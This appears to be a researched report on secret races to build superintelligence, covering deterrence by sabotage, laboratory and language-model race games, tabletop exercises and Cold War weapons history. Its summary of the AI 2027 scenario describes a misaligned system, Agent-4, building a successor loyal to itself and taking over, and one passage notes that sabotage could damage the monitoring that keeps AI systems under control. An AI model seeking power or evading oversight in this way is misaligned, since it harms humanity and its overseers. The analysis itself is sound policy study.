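*Situational Awareness* warns that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot police and soldiers would never rebel and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but think that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as that country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this danger because the government would develop the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

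An American victory might still be much better than a Chinese one, or the reverse, depending on who is judging. The case for racing also requires defeat to be bad enough to justify the risk of losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

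*The Manhattan Trap* uses an example to show why a state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In the example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards a Chinese victory or a Chinese loss of control as just as disastrous as its own loss of control. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10% risk.

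The example assumes the 20% stays the same. If an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, waiting would be safer. If an American project would provoke a Chinese one, the 20% is the wrong figure to compare with, because the United States would be partly causing the danger it was trying to escape.

### How the risk of losing control changes the best choice

The fact that countries or companies are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours do this.

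People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this is accurate depends on the risk of losing control. Suppose that two equally capable states can each build superintelligence or hold back. Compared with a world in which nobody builds it, winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −40 to both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system can cause a disaster. With these invented numbers, a state can expect the following:

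| Risk of losing control | Builds; rival holds back | Both hold back | Both build | Holds back; rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 0 | −2 | −11.5 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 2.5 | 0 | −6 | −14.5 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 30% | −5 | 0 | −12 | −19 | Do the same as the rival |
| 50% | −15 | 0 | −20 | −25 | Do the same as the rival |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. The last two are *trust dilemmas*, in which each state does best to copy its rival, as in the "Trust" range of Roussel and colleagues' model. Mutual restraint is then one of two equilibria. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control, the change comes when the risk reaches:

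W/(W + D) = 10/(10 + 40) = 20%

The harm from being beaten does not appear in this formula, but it affects how much a state needs to trust its rival. At a risk of 30%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 58% confident that its rival will too, or 68% if defeat were twice as bad. At a risk of 50%, with the original harm from defeat, 25% confidence is enough. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, secrecy is most likely to cause a race when the risk is just above the threshold, which here is 20%.

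*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states want security rather than conquest, so winning is worth little except as protection against a rival. *W* is then close to zero, and even a small risk turns the race into a trust dilemma. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. A government that hopes to shape the world's future would value winning more, and would need much more reassurance that its rival will cooperate.

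Restraint looks even better if either system can cause a disaster, which seems likely for projects that use near-human AI internally. If each system independently has a 30% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 51%. When both states build, each state's expected result then falls from −12 to −20.4, which is worse than the −19 it would get by holding back while its rival builds. With the values in the table, a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does once the risk from each system is above 25%.

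Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 30%, the first will build, and the second will follow unless it thinks either system could cause a disaster. One optimistic government can therefore start a race that a more worried one would have avoided.

### The dangers of a long approach

Another argument for speed does not depend on winning. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. States can count missiles, but much progress in AI is hidden in private code and data. A government that can't tell what its rival is capable of or intends may assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the nuclear powers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker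 route to AGI would shorten the dangerous period. AGI could then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

Her argument does not support a secret race, because she assumes that leading governments and companies can observe one another's test results, use of computing power and other signs of progress. In a fast race between hidden projects, the uncertainty would remain and governments would have less time to correct their mistakes. The forecasting help would also come only after AGI arrived, and only if its developers could trust it.

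The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks fierce competition leads developers to cut corners, with more serious consequences as AI improves. Brundage and Kreps also differ over how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the period is already short, so there is less to gain by hurrying through it.

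Roussel and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that states would find it easier to maintain a pause if they were less sure who was ahead. Kreps is partly concerned with uncertainty about what a rival intends to do. More openness about intentions would reduce the danger she describes without revealing which project was ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that does not want to race could try to stop its rivals from finishing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threatening to do this could prevent a race from starting. They think such threats would cost much less than a race and be more likely to succeed. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence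 would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, when it is usually clear what has happened, but a state relying on MAIM must act before its rival finishes. It has to know where the rival's computers are and how close the project is to a dangerous capability. The rival also has to know what would provoke an attack, or it could provoke one by accident.

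*Against racing to AGI* notes that threatening to attack data centres deters AI projects only if both sides already believe in the arrangement. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not expect an attack, so the threat will not deter it. The project size that would trigger an attack would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms and chips would let a smaller project do what once needed a very large one. Deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but probably not permanently.

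Other critics have doubted the scheme from the start. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against it in a 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examined what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

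### Hidden progress and dispersed computers

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that rivals could detect a superintelligence project from its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activities. They would find it harder to tell whether a known data centre was serving customers or automating AI research. A state could therefore have a clear target without knowing whether or when to attack it. Waiting for proof might leave it too late to act, but an attack based on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary commercial system.

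Hidden projects also make mistakes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical state that knows its rival has begun to hide its work. The state wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet, and considers firing missiles at it.

Dispersal weakens the threat in another way. Suppose a project has all its computers at one site, and a rival has an 80% chance of finding and disabling it. If success is worth 10 to the project and being stopped costs it 10, it can expect:

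0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6

The project is better off not starting. Now suppose it has five sites, each able to finish the work alone. If the rival has an independent 80% chance of disabling each site, its chance of disabling all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The project's expected payoff is now about 3.4, so the same threat no longer deters it. These numbers are invented, and one informant or a shared software flaw might expose every site at once. Today's largest training runs may also be hard to split up this way, though *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this will become easier.

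Spreading a project across more sites creates more opportunities for theft. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that extreme security would probably mean concentrating a project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage. A project at risk from both spies and missiles therefore cannot fully protect itself against either.

### Would a state really attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Political leaders may not take superintelligence seriously until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a physical strike on the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. For this last point, they cite Wildeford and Delaney and a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They find it hard to imagine either country going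 to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

They also argue that a state might overcome this reluctance and risk nuclear war if a rival's systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion. The United States took that risk during the Cuban missile crisis to prevent an unfavourable change in the balance of power. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a rival might hope to limit the conflict by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, expects a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before they produce a permanent advantage.

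In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. Even if Fearon is right that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed it could might attack out of fear. Secrecy makes such a mistaken belief harder to correct.

Covert sabotage seems more likely than open war, since the attacker can deny responsibility and the victim may not know whom to punish. But it may become less effective. *Against racing to AGI* points out that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states, and that advanced projects could use their own AI systems to find and fix security flaws. If sabotage stopped working, deterrence would become much more dangerous, because states would have only missiles left to threaten with and no milder option to try first.

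Attacks could also affect the risk of losing control. If the threat of sabotage slowed every project, researchers would have more time to make their systems safe. However, *Against racing to AGI* warns that states might train AI systems to watch and fight their rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. Sabotage could also damage the monitoring software a project uses to keep its systems under control.

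### Hiding, hurrying or stopping

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by strengthening or concealing its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rivals something that makes peace more attractive. Concealment is tempting because it doesn't require anyone else's agreement. But if rivals discover that a project is hiding something and can't tell what, they may become more willing to attack.

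A project that can't hide well enough may hurry instead. Suppose it needs six months to finish, or twelve with proper safety work, and each month brings a 10% chance of an attack that ends the project. Its chance of finishing is 28% (0.9^12) with the safety work and 53% (0.9^6) without it. Skipping the safety work nearly doubles the project's chance of finishing, so a threat of attack intended to prevent a dangerous system could make that system more dangerous.

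Stopping is the best response to a threat of attack only if it removes the threat. If rivals will attack a project when it crosses a known limit, and they can see whether it has crossed the limit, the project can avoid an attack by staying below it. But a secret project might stop and still be attacked by a rival that believed it was continuing.

MAIM is therefore most likely to produce restraint when states can see much of one another's work, and haste when they cannot. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that deterrence and cooperation could support each other, with deterrence giving states time and cooperation helping them use it better. But repeated threats might make states too hostile to cooperate at all. They would also give each state a reason to conceal its data centres, which its rivals would need to see to know that it had stopped.

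## Race games played by people and by language models

The models and strategic arguments depend on many assumptions about how people react when a rival pulls ahead or cuts corners. Researchers have studied these reactions in paid laboratory games and in exercises where experts and officials play the roles of governments and companies. Forecasters have also written detailed stories of how a race might unfold. None of this work compares a secret race with an open one, but it gives some idea of which reactions secrecy would affect.

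### A laboratory race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also pays more straight away. A player earns these amounts per round, in the game's own currency:

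| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with the most steps wins a prize of 100, and players who tie get 50 each.

In the game, a setback can wipe out a player's earnings from the race, but only if the player wins or ties. If that player was unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If the player was unsafe in half the rounds, the chance is half as high.

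In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. At the two higher risks, both players would do much better if both stayed safe.

But a player can win by being unsafe just once. If both players are otherwise safe throughout a nine-round race, one unsafe choice gives a player an extra half-step, which wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that player's chance of a setback is one-ninth of 90%, or 10%. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. A brief spell of unsafe play is therefore tempting in every version, as long as the rival does not do the same in response.

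### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Before collecting data, they registered predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they played the race.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90% risk. People who had taken bigger gambles in the separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

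In the 10% version, the figure was 64.0%. Lower risk may not explain the difference from the other two versions. The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing how people played the others, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at 60% risk and 43% at 90%. The difference between versions is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

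The temptation to sprint may partly explain why people reacted so little to the risk. It cannot fully explain this, because although one unsafe choice is a good bet at 90% risk, making them often is not. A winner who was unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. In the most detailed version of their analysis, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8 for a player whose own last move was safe (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%.

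The size of this effect depends on the method. In the statistical model the researchers planned in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28 (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline, so it attributes some of the similarity between partners to the pair as a whole.

The evidence that players who fall behind play unsafe more often is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further ahead would lower a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 43% (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.24 and no longer significant (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player was unsafe and the rival was safe, being further ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that does not separate these situations, position has no clear effect.

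Players who were unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. Their temperament could explain this, or their first move could have provoked their rival and started a cycle of unsafe play. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. Patterns found by searching data afterwards also need a new experiment to confirm them.

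Fernández Domingos and Han compared the results with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Each player in the model always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or opens with one of the two and then copies the rival's last move. When a strategy's success strongly affects whether it spreads, the model predicts about 99% unsafe play at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players' behaviour changed far less with the level of risk. The model comes closer to their choices only when success matters much less and players switch strategies at random more often.

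The predicted drop at 90% depends on the game's rule that only a winner can suffer a setback. Under that rule, a player facing an unsafe rival can do best by staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the risk. A race to near-human AI would probably not work this way, because being behind would not protect a project from a disaster that the leader caused.

### The same race between language models

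The same two researchers later worked with a larger team to test seven language models on the game (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Several of the models were small, cheap versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were also more cautious than people, at 22% and 33%. The models differed just as much in how they responded to risk:

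| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply to the level of risk. It almost always acted unsafely at 10% risk and almost never did at 90%, so its average unsafe rate of 33% is not typical of its behavior at either level.

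A model whose average is close to the human one may still be reacting to different things. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, nearly the same as people. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model for each group to predict its next move. The rival's last move made up 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Despite its similar average, GPT-5.4-nano would therefore probably not respond to a rival's restraint as people do.

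People also played in more varied ways than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among people. GPT-5-nano followed three of them in 95% of cases. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because the human sample contained 340 individuals, while each model was one system playing 60 times.

Instructions greatly affected how safely the models played. The researchers described the company's executive to the models in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a project used AI agents to help manage its research, the agents' caution might depend heavily on what the project told them about its priorities.

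It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Retelling the game as a different story, with letters in place of the words "safe" and "unsafe", changed its rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. The researchers did not run these checks on the seven models they compared with people, so those models' choices may also depend on wording that should make no difference.

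### Three, four and five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with more than two players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, well above its rate of 54% in the opening rounds of the two-player game.

These races can't separate the effect of a third rival on a model's recklessness from the effect of a lower reward for caution, because adding players also changes the payments. Each round has a fixed amount to share out, and each safe player pays a cost of 1. Two safe players earn 1 each per round, while five safe players lose 0.2 each. The races therefore don't settle the disagreement between the one-shot models over whether extra rivals make each project less careful.

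Position in the race had no consistent effect either. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described a risk-taking executive, it chose them 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is weak evidence of how leading affects a player. Unsafe moves are faster, so a player who keeps choosing them is more likely to become the leader. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the effect of position in the human experiment.

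### What hiding the moves might change

In both experiments, players saw each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it. In the human experiment, the main prize was worth only £2. The results therefore don't show how people behave when rivals work in secret or when a disaster would harm everyone.

They do suggest one way secrecy might matter. If people tend to copy a rival's last move, they have to guess when they can't see it.

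Suppose players are unsafe 65% of the time after seeing an unsafe move and 50% of the time after seeing a safe one, as in the example above. If they can see each other's moves, their rate of unsafe play, *p*, settles where:

p = 0.65p + 0.5(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 59%

If the moves are hidden, the rate rises to 65% when each player assumes that the other is always unsafe and falls to 50% when each assumes that the other is always safe. Secrecy would therefore make this race more dangerous only if players overestimated how reckless their rivals were.

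This calculation assumes that a rival's move causes the response, and that people react as strongly to a guess as to a move they have seen. The change in either direction is under 10 percentage points, so an experiment on secrecy would need many participants to detect it. The effect could be larger where the stakes are higher.

### Exercises with experts and officials

Tabletop exercises allow actions that the laboratory race leaves out, such as lying, negotiating and stealing. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024, its facilitators described patterns from 43 games they had run over four years. Players often covertly stole one another's models, and a late surprise could overturn an outcome that had seemed settled. Players reached international agreements in some games but had trouble making them robust.

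The facilitators drew these observations from running the games. They did not compare groups that could hide their progress with groups that could not, so the games cannot show whether secrecy caused the thefts or weakened the agreements. Facilitators may also remember a dramatic betrayal better than an uneventful game.

Results like these also depend on the rules, since players will steal more if theft takes few resources and is likely to succeed. Still, the thefts show that players may see stealing a lead as a good alternative to building one, which supports the concern that a secret project's lead could be shorter than its members believe. They don't provide an estimate of how often a real state would succeed at such theft.

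Later exercises with published methods mostly deal with a different problem. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security, and must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used a similar method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members in each session.

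These exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, such as uncertainty over who should act. But all the players are on the same side, so no opposing team responds to their decisions. To learn about a race, the organisers would need at least two competing teams that could choose what to disclose. They could then run the same scenario many times with different disclosure rules. That would be expensive with senior officials, and even a few dozen games might be too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of the players' personalities.

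### A written story of a hidden race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a fictional race that takes place largely inside companies. OpenBrain, an American company, is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat both its American rivals and China's leading company, DeepCent. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's best systems. OpenBrain then builds stronger systems and keeps the most powerful one for internal use.

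By autumn, OpenBrain's researchers have found evidence that this system, Agent-4, is misaligned. DeepCent is only about two months behind. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to systems whose step-by-step reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials. According to the summary of AI 2027, this gives them power over humanity's fate, which they mostly use well. OpenBrain avoids losing control in this ending, but everyone else depends on the restraint of a small group.

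The story shows how theft, a shrinking lead and secret decisions could combine, whereas the formal models treat them separately. But it doesn't estimate how likely these events are. If a story depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is only about 11%.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, makes a similar point about its details in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his colleagues tried to write what they thought most likely on the main questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They then had to fill in specifics they knew were each unlikely, including the exact goals the AI would develop.

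After publication, the AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later and then, beginning with its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), earlier again. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also revises the size of OpenBrain's lead, placing two strong American competitors only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A two-month pause without an agreement would therefore put OpenBrain behind both of them. This version also departs from the ending in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

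### An experiment that would test secrecy

A modified version of the laboratory race could test secrecy directly. It would need to separate a rival's capability from its conduct, because the theory suggests that revealing them has different effects. Each player could start with a random advantage of up to two steps. The organisers would then assign each pair at random to one of four conditions:

| | Rival's choices hidden | Rival's choices shown |
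|---|---|---|
| **Rival's starting position hidden** | Players know only their own position and choices | Players can check restraint but don't know who began ahead |
| **Rival's starting position shown** | Players know who began ahead but can't check restraint | Players know both |

When choices are hidden, the running score would have to be hidden too. Otherwise, players could tell whether a rival had played safe by seeing whether it had moved 1 step or 1.5.

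If the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh are right, showing players the starting positions should encourage unsafe play in hostile pairs that are nearly level, while showing them the choices should help them maintain restraint. Assigning the starting positions at random would also test whether being behind causes unsafe play, which the existing data cannot establish.

The setback should become a common disaster. For example, its probability could be 60% multiplied by the share of both players' choices that were unsafe, and it could wipe out both players' earnings. For two players who start level, an average race would then give these expected results:

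- If both are always safe, each earns 59.
- If both are always unsafe, each earns 27.
- If only one is always unsafe, that player earns 85 and the other earns about 4.

Each player would still be tempted to race, but staying behind would no longer protect them. Running this version alongside the original, in which the setback is private, would show how much difference a shared danger makes.

Another set of pairs could see each other's choices three rounds late, to imitate a deployment lag. In every condition, the organisers could pay players for correctly guessing what their rival had just done. If hidden choices led to more unsafe play, these guesses would show whether players had become too pessimistic about their rivals or had noticed that they could cheat without being caught.

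A new experiment would need about 70 pairs per condition to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 270 pairs to detect a difference of 5 points. These estimates are based on how much participants varied in the existing experiment, and they assume a correlation of 0.5 between partners. Four conditions of 270 pairs would require about 2,200 people, and paying them at the existing rates would cost at most about £15,000.

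Language models could help the organisers find confusing instructions beforehand, but their sensitivity to wording makes them a poor substitute for human players. A smaller version played by teams of company executives and officials would also be useful, because a board or cabinet that has to argue over its decision may react to a hidden rival quite differently from one person with £2 at stake.

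## What earlier secret weapons programmes show

The players in these experiments knew they had a rival, but governments with secret weapons programmes have often had to guess whether anyone was racing against them. Ord (2022) suggests in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the history of the bomb projects may help people developing AI today. The missile and biological weapons programmes of the Cold War offer further evidence. In each case, historians can now compare what a government believed about its rivals with what those rivals were doing, and can describe accidents that officials hid at the time.

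### Racing against a German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American effort, and there were good reasons for that fear. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States and, after the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, quickly rebuilt it.

In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran an atomic research laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones.

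They did know a bomb was possible, but they thought it would be much harder to build. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They also thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed.

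The Americans raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany because they did not know that the German programme hardly existed. Not knowing about the Manhattan Project also led the Germans to hold back. If German leaders had known its size, they might have given their own work priority, though they were short of labour and raw materials.

### Why the work went on

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. It had a spy inside Germany, could easily follow the movements of the leading physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories needed to build one. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while some reports remained unexplained.

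Groves couldn't rule out a German bomb programme just because a search had failed to find one. Suppose he initially thought there was a 50% chance that Germany had one, and that a search would miss a real programme 20% of the time. One search that found nothing would lower the probability to 17%, and a second, independent search that found nothing would lower it to 4%. If a German monopoly on the bomb would be a hundred times as bad as continuing the American project, even a 4% chance would justify continuing.

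The Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for evidence of German atomic weapons. In November 1944 it found German research papers in Strasbourg. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, calling the papers "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. But Goudsmit wrote this years later. At the time, as Wellerstein notes, even he wanted confirmation, and Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the Allies seized the German material and scientists in the spring of 1945.

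The Manhattan Project began as a way to deter a German bomb, but it gradually became a plan to use an atomic bomb against Japan, which had none. In February 1944, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he described the race in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear there was no race, and he may have had other reasons too.

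The first test took place eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg. An AI project that began out of fear of a rival might also continue after the fear had gone, especially if it had found customers or military uses by then.

### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project took some extreme risks seriously. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. The reaction could spread only if it released energy faster than the hot gas lost energy. Hans Bethe and other colleagues calculated that this would not happen.

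In a fuller report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the reaction would always lose more energy than it gained. Even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6. But the report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, and they still recommended further work. Scientists under wartime pressure had investigated the danger, but only people with access to the secret could check their reasoning. The scientists were also studying a physical reaction whose energy they could calculate, whereas no comparable calculation can give the chance that an AI system will escape control.

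Secrecy caused a more ordinary danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the Army had not told the staff there what the material was for. The staff were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, partly because they did not know that a chain reaction needs much less uranium when the uranium is dissolved in water. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material behaved. The officers agreed to tell them, and this small breach of secrecy made the project safer without stopping it.

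Los Alamos also had fatal criticality accidents, in which nuclear material begins an unintended chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. In May 1946, Louis Slotin's screwdriver slipped as he lowered a metal shell over the same core. Each man died within a month of his accident.

Daghlian's and Slotin's accidents at Los Alamos both happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so neither is good evidence that racing makes people careless. Secrecy does not explain the second accident either, since Slotin knew how Daghlian had died. Los Alamos switched to remote controls for such experiments only after Slotin's accident. Habits formed during a race may outlast it, but researchers can also take needless risks when nobody is racing.

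### A Soviet bomb four years early

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. The historian Vince Houghton writes that intelligence agencies, scientists and political leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953. It tested one in August 1949.

Spies were part of the reason. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied its design. The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, espionage explains at most about half of the American error, and the rest came from underestimating Soviet scientists and industry.

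The United States began a crash programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without that programme to steal from.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's current lead in AI with its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". The comparison is a warning to any front-runner that plans to use part of its lead to work on safety, because American officials expected their monopoly to last about twice as long as it did.

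### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile able to reach the United States. Soon afterwards, it launched the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in these missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in 1959 by announcing that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

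Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compare official American forecasts from February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established:

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast by most intelligence agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
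| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The main forecast of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have deployed by mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts knew that the country was still testing its first model and assumed that it would deploy large numbers. But the missile was cumbersome, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

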